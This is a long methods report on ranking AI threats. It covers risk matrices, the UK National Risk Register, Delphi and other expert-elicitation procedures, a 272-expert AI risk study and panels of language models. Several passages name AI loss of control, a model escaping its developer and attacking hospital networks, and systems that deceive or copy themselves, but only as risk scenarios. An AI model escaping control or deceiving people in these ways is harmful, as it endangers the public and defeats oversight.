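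If the unit wants a matrix for that first sort, it should write down a range for each scenario's probability and death toll before looking at the cells. It can then use bands whose limits rise by a constant factor, with no open-ended bands, and add the likelihood and impact scores. Scenarios one point apart should count as tied. Any scenario in the highest impact bands should go forward for closer study whatever its total, because a tenfold error in a very small probability is easy to make and changes the score by more than a point.

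## How people fill in and read risk matrices

Even if the unit adopts the repaired matrix, with bands that rise by a constant factor and scores that analysts add, the six analysts must still choose a band for each scenario, and officials must still interpret the result. Both groups make mistakes that no scoring rule can correct.

### Why raters disagree

Two analysts can agree about a threat and still put it in different cells, because a word such as "unlikely" means different probabilities to different people. David Budescu and colleagues studied this with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 per cent. In their 2009 experiment, the numbers readers gave departed from these definitions even when the readers could look them up. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries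 and 17 languages, readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. The unit should therefore write the range every time it uses the word, rather than rely on a table of definitions at the front of its paper.

Vague words cause the most confusion when probabilities are small. British intelligence analysts use a "yardstick" that gives each phrase a probability range, and its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5 per cent. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) divides that range into three of its five likelihood bands. Two analysts could both use "remote chance" correctly when one means 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 25, a 400-fold difference.

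Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In 2009, Eric Smith, William Siefert and David Drain analysed matrices from industry and found signs that teams pulled likelihood ratings towards the middle and set consequence ratings too high. Nobody knew the true size of the risks, so they inferred this from the pattern of ratings and earlier research on judgement.

This habit of avoiding extreme scores reliably brings the scores closer together, so the matrix separates fewer of the risks. It doesn't always push a rare catastrophe down the list. In the earlier four-scenario example, loss of control scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A rater who dislikes extremes might give it 2 and 4, which leaves the sum at 6 and raises the product from 5 to 8.

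A third reason raters disagree is that they imagine different versions of the same scenario. The invented figures below are for an AI-aided attack on hospitals and use the bands from the four-scenario example.

| Version of the attack | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood + impact | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some operations cancelled | 20% | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 |
| Emergency care stops in one region | 2% | 500 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 |
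| Emergency care stops nationwide for weeks | 0.1% | 50,000 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 50 |

An analyst who pictures cancelled operations and one who pictures a national collapse would both report a total of 6. They would appear to agree, although the second analyst's scenario has 25 times as much expected harm.

Assessors in Ball and Watt's study gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards from everyday leisure and travel. Professionals with detailed technical information can also differ widely. In ASSURANCE, a European project that reported in 2002, seven teams separately analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen were far apart, but the teams that took probability into account largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. Ranking by consequences alone could lead to completely different conclusions.

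This is mildly encouraging for anyone who needs only a ranking. But the teams assessed a familiar kind of plant with known ways of failing, and they did not fill in a simple five-by-five grid, so the result is weak evidence that analysts would agree on the order of AI threats.

The unit can easily check how closely its analysts agree. Each analyst scores the scenarios alone and, for each one, writes down a percentage probability, an estimated death toll and two sentences describing the version they imagined. If two analysts wrote "unlikely" but meant 3 and 30 per cent, they can fix the problem in a minute. If they imagined the same events and their estimates still differ tenfold, they disagree about how likely or how deadly those events are, and they should report both estimates instead of averaging them.

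### Reading the grid

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Holly Sutherland and colleagues used two online experiments to test whether members of the public could compare risks on a matrix. The first had 1,426 participants, matched to the British population by age and sex. Each participant saw hypothetical flood risks, called A and B, in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger towards the high end of each scale, or a short paragraph of text.

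Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood risks had fallen more in likelihood. The average scores were 7.20 with square cells, 7.21 with text, 7.60 with the standard matrix and 7.75 with growing cells. Only the growing cells beat the text by more than chance would easily explain, and the advantage was about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also tested the labels. Some people saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. They also varied whether the meaning of the bands appeared in a separate key or directly on the axes.

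| Labels and position of the key | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people with the new labels could work out directly from the axis. Growing cells made no significant difference compared with the standard matrix in either experiment. People who read plain text with the new labels and a separate key did about as well as people who used a matrix, so the grid itself added little when there were only two risks to compare.

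The labels have a second advantage, which the experiments did not examine. Multiplying the usual scores of 1 to 5 produces the reversals described in the last section, but multiplying scores of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 ranks risks in the same order as adding their band numbers. A risk in likelihood band 4 and impact band 3 gets 125 × 25 = 3,125, or 5⁵, as does every other pair of bands that adds up to 7. Officials who still multiply would then be doing the right calculation, provided each band represents five times the one below it and the top band isn't open-ended.

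Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about the research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, reports 11 correct answers out of 18 on a redesigned matrix, compared with 7 on an ordinary one. The redesign combines growing cells with the new labels, and the labels accounted for nearly all of the improvement. According to the leaflet, the British government used growing cells in its 2020 register. The 2025 edition also had them, but it still numbered its bands from 1 to 5 instead of using the more helpful labels.

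The leaflet also describes studies of colour, in which people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, even though the designer decides where the colour boundaries go. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise against using colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them, but many organisations use red, yellow and green matrices.

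These experiments did not test whether people can fill in a matrix correctly, or whether an organisation that uses one works on the right threats. Participants saw one or two risks at a time, whereas an official may see seventy. Most had little experience of matrices. In the first experiment, the design had no detectable effect on those who had some, but there were too few of them to rule one out. The results about reading matrices apply to AI threats too, since people should misread a fivefold scale whether it describes floods or cyberattacks. Even the group with the best design got about seven of the 18 answers wrong.

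### The British register

The British government puts floods, terrorist attacks and power failures on a single matrix in its National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. Departments score the risks they are responsible for, and outside experts challenge the scores.

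For every entry, the department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely ones. Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that without a specified version, the government might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The rule deals with the hospital problem above, because the likelihood and the impact now refer to the same events. But departments still have to decide what counts as "highly unlikely", and they might exclude the 0.1 per cent version of the hospital attack, which accounts for most of the expected deaths in the table. Talbot's "worst credible outcome" has the same weakness.

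The likelihood bands are the same as in the four-scenario example, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. They cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. The resulting scores aren't quite comparable, although the UK Government describes them as such. If an accident and an attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening every year, the accident has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4.0 per cent chance over two years and scores 3. On a register like this, an extremist's use of AI would look less likely than an equally probable fault in a widely used model.

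Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The threshold for deaths rises about fivefold from one band to the next, but the threshold for economic losses rises tenfold. At the bottom of band 2, nine deaths count the same as a loss of £10 million, or about £1.1 million a death. At the bottom of band 5, 1,001 deaths count the same as £10 billion, or about £10 million a death. The scale therefore puts a higher monetary value on each death in larger disasters, a judgement that ministers may not be willing to defend.

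Officials also combine some sensitive risks into groups and plot each group at the average of its members' scores. If one attack would kill five people and another 5,000, their impact scores are 1 and 5. The average score is 3, which stands for 41 to 200 deaths, but the attacks would kill about 2,500 people on average. Grouping AI threats this way could hide the worst one.

Scores can also change greatly when officials reassess a risk. The 2025 National Risk Register put failure of the water supply in the lowest impact band. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts it in the highest, because further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. Water supply is an old and well-understood system, and if a department can be four bands out about that, a single impact score for an AI catastrophe deserves little trust.

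### Where AI fits

The register's matrix is for acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It has moved such risks to the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them. According to the 2025 register, the classified assessment no longer includes them either, though outsiders can't check what it contains about particular AI attacks or accidents.

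AI does affect the scores of other entries. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the acute risks they assess. Seven risks joined the register in July 2026, including cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links these to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

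Loss of control has a less certain place in the national risk register. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the security minister Dan Jarvis (2026) answered a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include it. He said the science department's own AI risk register included such scenarios, but he did not commit to including them in the national one.

One argument for keeping it off the matrix is that any precise position would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 described both the likelihood and the impact as uncertain, and reported that experts disagree about when, if ever, it will become a significant risk. An analyst who had to pick a cell could reasonably choose almost any likelihood.

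But uncertainty doesn't make a risk chronic. The unit's fifth scenario, the slow transfer of decisions to machines, fits the government's definition of a chronic risk well, but a model escaping its developer and attacking a hospital network would be a discrete event and an obvious emergency. The government seems to accept this in practice. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and announced work on how to respond. Officials could put such an incident on the matrix and show the wide uncertainty with lines extending from the plotted point, as the individual pages for other entries already do.

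### Reviews of government methods

Two outside reviews have influenced the register. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the government's risk assessments and its neglect of unlikely but severe events. It wanted the government to publish its assessments unless it had a good security reason not to. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the classified method at the government's request. It recommended more outside challenge, several scenarios for each risk and more attention to how one disaster sets off another. It also wanted decisions to depend less on likelihood, which is often little better than a guess, and more on impact and preparedness.

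The government accepted much of this. It lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years and brought in more experts. The 2023 edition contained some previously classified information, and officials called it the most transparent yet, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. Departments can now add or revise risks at any time instead of waiting for the next full assessment.

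The use of a reasonable worst case is still disputed. Before 2020, British planners based their pandemic scenario on influenza, and in 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report called for moving away from reliance on single scenarios. The government says it now considers several versions when it plans. Most entries still appear on the matrix as a single point, which is easier to read than several points but also easier to mistake for the whole risk.

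People also disagree about which risks belong on the list. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Siân Berry, 2026) describes a letter in which four MPs asked the government to add risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty. The scoring method can't settle this kind of disagreement, because people only score risks that are already on the list.

Defenders of the register can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that it is a planning tool, not a forecast. The government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. A hospital with a working generator is better off whatever caused the blackout, so much of this preparation is still useful if a hazard is in the wrong cell. This is a good defence of the register as a guide to emergency planning, but it does little to justify using the same matrix to choose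 which AI threats to prevent, because preparing for a blackout does not stop a model from escaping.

The US National Research Council was much harsher about the Department of Homeland Security. Its 2010 review examined methods that typically combined threat, vulnerability and consequence. Except for natural disasters, the reviewers found no risk analysis at the department that was yet good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods were valid or reliable. They also warned against treating the three factors as independent for terrorism. Attackers look for weak targets, so a change in vulnerability changes the threat.

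The American reviewers concluded that terrorism and natural disasters could not be combined in one meaningful measure of risk, but the British register puts both on one grid. The British approach seems reasonable for a rough picture of what could go wrong, and officials do have to divide one budget between both kinds of danger. But the reviewers' objection applies strongly to AI. An extremist responds to the unit's defences and an escaped model might, whereas a fault in a payment system doesn't. The likelihood scores for the extremist and the model describe how each would behave under the present defences, so they could be out of date as soon as the unit spends its money on new defences.

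The US Government Accountability Office's *Disaster Risk* (September 2026) calls for improvements to the National Risk Index, which communities use to look up their level of disaster risk.

### Signs that a matrix is misleading its users

On the 2026 British matrix, 11 of the 73 entries are in the middle cell, and 29 have the middle impact score. Only eight have the highest or lowest impact score. Raters may be avoiding the ends of the scale, or the list may contain many medium-sized disasters, and the matrix can't show which. In 2025, poor air quality and the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications were both in the middle cell. If the unit can fund work on only two threats, crowding in the middle does little harm, but when the top is crowded, the unit has to choose among the top threats some other way, usually by going with whoever argues best.

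Users should also check whether the top band has an upper limit. The 2026 matrix puts the failure of the water supply in the same cell as a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. The problem would be worse for the unit's own list, where the network attack would kill 4,000 people and the pathogen release two million. Both score 5 for impact on the British scale. Over two years, the network attack scores 4 for likelihood and the pathogen release scores 1, so the matrix ranks the network attack higher, though its expected harm is only about a tenth as large.

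Reviewers should return any likelihood score that doesn't state a time period, because the score depends on the period. If a scenario has a steady 0.5 per cent chance each year, it scores 2 for one year, 3 for ten years and 4 for thirty. Two analysts who agree completely about the threat could therefore score it two bands apart if one is thinking about the next year and the other about the next thirty.

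Finally, the unit can double the limits of the bands and check whether the ranking changes. Take one threat with a 6 per cent chance of killing 190 people and another with a 4 per cent chance of killing 300. Their expected deaths are almost equal, at 11.4 and 12, and on the British bands both have a total score of 7. Doubling the likelihood limits puts the second threat ahead, by 7 to 6. Doubling the impact limits instead puts the first ahead by the same margin. If a change like this alters which two threats get the money, the choice depends on where the limits are set, and the analysts should go back to the estimates.

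## Asking a panel of experts

A matrix only sorts the estimates it is given. The unit's six analysts don't know enough about virology, power grids and machine learning to supply every estimate, so they will have to ask experts. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect estimates, because the first number anyone mentions tends to become everyone's starting point, and junior people hesitate to contradict senior ones. Several procedures are designed to draw on the experts' knowledge without these pressures.

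### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps, which the unit could follow like this.

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing and the same precisely worded question.
2. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates.
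4. The experts read the summary, then revise their estimates or leave them alone.
5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers settle, then takes the mean or the median.

Suppose four experts estimate the chance that AI agents attacking power and hospital networks will kill more than 1,000 people within five years. They answer 1, 2, 4 and 25 per cent. Their reasons show that the fourth expert counted patients who die months later because hospitals postponed their treatment, which the others had overlooked. But she also counted attacks in which AI played no real part. In the second round they answer 2, 3, 5 and 6 per cent, so the mean falls from 8 per cent to 4 and the median rises from 3 to 4. These experts had good reasons to change their estimates. If the fourth had lowered hers only because 25 looked odd beside the other numbers, the answers would have converged in much the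 same way without anyone learning anything.

Gene Rowe and George Wright published the best-known review of the experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They had no consistent advantage over groups run by other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, where participants can remember useful facts.

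A later experiment was less favourable to Delphi. In 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong gave 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Delphi was more accurate than the average of separate estimates, but its overall advantage over face-to-face meetings was too small to distinguish from chance. Delphi therefore probably helps a little, but it is slow for a field like AI. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months.

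### IDEA and Cooke's method

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* sets out the procedure. Each expert first looks into the question alone and gives low, high and best estimates. The group then sees and discusses everyone's answers, and each expert privately answers again. The facilitator averages these second answers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that the discussion is meant to share information and clear up ambiguous words, not to reach a consensus.

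Experts can also fix a poorly framed question before they answer it. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a project on African wildlife, the lead experts presented draft groupings of species at an opening meeting and often revised them after hearing from the other participants. A panel on AI threats could use its opening meeting to agree on which version of each scenario to judge.

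In the IDEA case study, 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements of conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers nearly always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved them further. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people judged whether 25 findings from social science would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and classified 84 per cent of them correctly. Both studies are good evidence for pooling judgements, but weaker evidence for the particular steps of IDEA, because neither included groups that discussed the questions without a procedure.

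*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA's developers have used it in intelligence analysis and biosecurity, so it would not be an unusual choice for the unit.

Roger Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, gives some experts more weight than others. Every expert answers test questions to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

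The analyst then compares each expert's record with that pattern. If s is the share of true answers in each of the four positions and p is the share expected (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), the mismatch over N questions is

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts the mismatch into the expert's accuracy score, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a mismatch of 1.8 and a score of 0.62. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges are too narrow, has a mismatch of 12.4 and a score of 0.006.

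The analyst multiplies this score by a second one for how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can score well by giving very wide ranges for every answer. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative as the first's, the first gets 98 per cent of the weight. Analysts often also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts who score below it.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They worked out the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted answers beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with informativeness. They were about twice as informative as the plain average but less well calibrated, so a unit that fears false precision about catastrophes might reasonably prefer the plain average. Robert Clemen had also found, in a smaller set of studies,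 that the advantage on new questions was too slight to rule out chance.

Writing the test questions is the harder problem with AI. The unit could ask how many security incidents a national agency will report this quarter, or how a new model will score on a test of hacking ability. Experts who do well on these questions know the field and the limits of their knowledge. But 20 such questions can't test how well someone judges very rare events, and neither can short-range forecasts.

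When there are no test answers, an analyst can weight experts by their behaviour, such as how widely they reasoned or how willing they were to change their minds. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* compared a range of these rules on three datasets. Most performed similarly, and most did better than the simple average or the median, so the choice of rule probably matters less than the choice of experts.

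### Agreement without accuracy

Experts on a panel usually move closer to agreement, but this does not necessarily bring them closer to the truth. In 2011, researchers at ETH Zurich had 144 students answer factual questions about Switzerland five times over. Only some of the students saw the others' answers between rounds. Their answers converged and they became more confident, but their average was no more accurate. The students exchanged numbers without reasons. A Delphi facilitator who circulates only the average also leaves out the experts' reasons, which are the useful part of the feedback.

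Averaging experts' estimates reduces the errors they make independently but not the ones they share. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, averaging n experts reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 120 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. The errors of experts in one small field could easily be that correlated, so a long list of panellists can greatly exaggerate how much independent knowledge went into an estimate.

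Running two panels is one way to find out how much a result depends on the panel. Lorenz and Fritz compare two human panels that estimated how much an AI model of a given ability would help someone develop malware. The panels' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Both gave higher probabilities as the model's ability rose, but almost any panel would, so this agreement is weak evidence that two panels would put pathogens and cyberattacks in the same order.

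### The 272-expert study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the Delphi method to AI on a scale few government units could match. The study recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79 per cent) finished all of them.

The panel worked from a list of 24 risks, which an earlier MIT project, the AI Risk Repository, had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. Experts judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage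 to privacy and democracy. Two of the ten are shown below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

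The experts did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the panel's average chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. These were the top five by average severity:

| Risk | Raters | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
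|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

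Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe: the three marked 11 or 12 per cent in the table, plus environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell most for several of the risks that started highest. The researchers say they can't tell whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or whether higher estimates had more room to fall. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another a company policy.

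The panel also rated AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks. It gave most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

### What the averages hide

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics tie at 3.49, so a unit that can fund only two of these risks can't choose among them by score. Yet the chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points higher for each of the first two than for competitive dynamics. The risks tie because the researchers averaged the severity levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. A risk with a 20 per cent chance of level 1, 30 of level 2, 30 of level 3, 15 of level 4 and 5 of level 5 scores 2.55.

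Two invented threats show how this affects catastrophes. To compare their expected deaths, suppose the four levels in the table stand for 0, 10, 10,000 and 1 million deaths.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (2) | 0% | 25% |
| Substantial (3) | 50% | 25% |
| Severe (4) | 50% | 25% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 0% | 25% |
| **Average severity** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Expected deaths** | About 5,000 | About 252,500 |

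The averages are the same, although threat B has 50 times the expected deaths and is the only one that can end in catastrophe. The step from level 4 to level 5 adds one point, the same as the step from 1 to 2, so a chance of a minor outcome can offset an equal chance of a catastrophic one in the average.

Using levels that rise by a constant factor fixed the likelihood-impact matrix, but it doesn't fix this problem. Suppose levels 2 to 5 stood for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. Both threats would still average 3.5, which corresponds to 316 deaths, but the expected deaths would be 550 for A and about 2,780 for B. Adding logarithms works when a scenario has one probability and one death toll, but averaging them over many possible death tolls corresponds to the geometric mean, which barely rises when there is a small chance of enormous harm.

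Ranking by average severity gives a different order from ranking by the chance of catastrophe. The panel gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information, yet false information is in the top five by average severity and misalignment is not. A team that cares mainly about catastrophes should rank by the chance of catastrophe, not average severity, although the intervals around those chances overlap so much that they support a rough grouping better than an exact order.

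The figure of 12.8 or 21.5 per cent is an average across raters. If four-fifths of them gave dangerous capabilities a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 87.5 per cent, the mean would be 21.5 per cent, though no rater's estimate would be close to that. The researchers report that experts differed sharply on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. They did not apply their consensus test to the severity ratings, which is reasonable because the test was designed for single ratings and these were whole distributions. The study therefore does not show that the 272 experts agreed on the ranking.

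A second question produced a different order. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, about twice the 12.5 per cent that each risk would get if people chose three at random. Power centralization followed with 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The researchers say the two orders may differ because people worry about vivid risks outside their own field, or because they care about something the severity scale doesn't measure.

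### One word for very different harms

The top level, catastrophe, could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which values a life at $100,000. American agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At that value, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths, so two outcomes in the top level can differ a hundredfold in severity, and the gap could be larger because the level has no upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that different kinds of harm in the same level may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

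Counting a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe affects which risks look catastrophic. An expert on unemployment can reach that figure without imagining a single death, while an expert on weapons may be thinking about a pandemic. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts had to say how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". That could mean the total harm over five years, in which case fraud costing $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe. During a pilot, testers objected to a threshold of $10 billion because some risks already do that much damage every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left no level that covered a loss of $50 billion.

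Most importantly for a ranking, different people judged different risks. If the 68 people who rated competitive dynamics are gloomier than the 71 who rated false information, the first risk will rank higher even if the two groups would agree about everything after talking. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check for this by comparing two risks using only ratings from experts who judged both.

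### Eighteen risks at 10 per cent

If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. With mitigation, 24 independent risks at 5 per cent each would still give a 71 per cent chance. Few people who work on AI risk would accept the 85 per cent figure, so either the risks are far from independent or some of the estimates are too high.

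The researchers reply that they never asked for this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. This reply is sound but limited. Suppose AI development has a 20 per cent chance of going badly, in which case each risk has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none does. Each risk then has a 10 per cent chance, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is no more than 20 per cent.

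Overlapping definitions have the same effect. If developers race to release a model and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers accept that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the last two categories. This overlap keeps the numbers coherent, but it complicates decisions for anyone who wants to fund work on the top two categories, because dangerous capabilities and weapons may be largely the same catastrophe counted twice.

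However, correlation doesn't show that the estimates are right. The panel judged 24 risks separately, which may have inflated the total through the unpacking effect, people's tendency to assign a higher total probability to an event when they judge its parts separately. Also asking the panel for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have shown how much of the total came from the splitting.

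MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, argues that most established systems for governing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The full paper more cautiously describes 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warns that small changes to the wording of the scale could move individual risks across it. A regulator therefore shouldn't base a legal duty on whether a risk scored 9 or 11.

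### Who answered, and how

The researchers acknowledge the panel's weaknesses. They chose specialists in AI risk, who need not be good at forecasting, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly gave it a probability of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried about them than those who don't. Letting participants choose the risks they knew best may have made this worse, since people often study a danger because they think it is serious.

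Any exaggeration may have changed the ranking, because there is no reason to expect that everyone exaggerated by the same amount. The researchers point out that security disasters are easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change, which would push the weapons category up and the slow transfer of decisions to machines down. They also note that 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that a category such as weapons combines a state's autonomous drones with a lone attacker using a chatbot. They left ratings of harm to AI systems themselves out of the main results because those ratings were so hard to interpret.

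In later rounds, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers. This saved effort but made keeping an answer the easiest choice, so unchanged answers are weak evidence that the experts had reconsidered them. For at least some questions, a language model summarized the panel's comments, and its summary appeared above them. A slanted summary would have pushed every reader in the same direction, and averaging the answers can't remove a shared error.

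The researchers say they did not ask which safeguards would work or how much each would cost. For a reader deciding what to fund, this is probably the most serious gap.

### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with language models. They had a model answer as several personas in turn, each with a different professional background. A model also acted as facilitator and wrote the anonymous summary between rounds. The unit could run such a panel in an afternoon and repeat it whenever the evidence changed, so the quality of the answers matters a good deal.

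The main test used three collections of hacking tasks on which other researchers had already measured AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results with descriptions, and asked for the missing number. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

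The panels used real knowledge about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation turned negative on two of the three collections and was weak on the third. But the high correlations slightly overstate the panels' skill, because one collection mixed three types of task of very different difficulty. Within a single type, the correlation was only 0.71. The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly, since their stated ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

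For each of these predictions, five personas answered once and the researchers took the mean. There was no feedback or second round, so this wasn't a test of Delphi either. The result is evidence that a well-informed model can fill in a missing score.

Filling in a missing score is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The panel had results from up to 22 other agents to work from, and the answer usually fell within their range. On one collection, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. An AI catastrophe would also fall outside what the panel had seen, because there is no list of similar catastrophes with known probabilities. An error of five percentage points is small for a success rate of 60 per cent, but it is 50 times a probability of 0.1 per cent.

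Comparisons with human experts fit this pattern. Lorenz and Fritz used two models to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050, under strong warming, the models' middle estimates were about half the specialists'. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers were on average within 5 points of one human panel's, closer than the two human panels were to each other, but nobody knows which panel was right.

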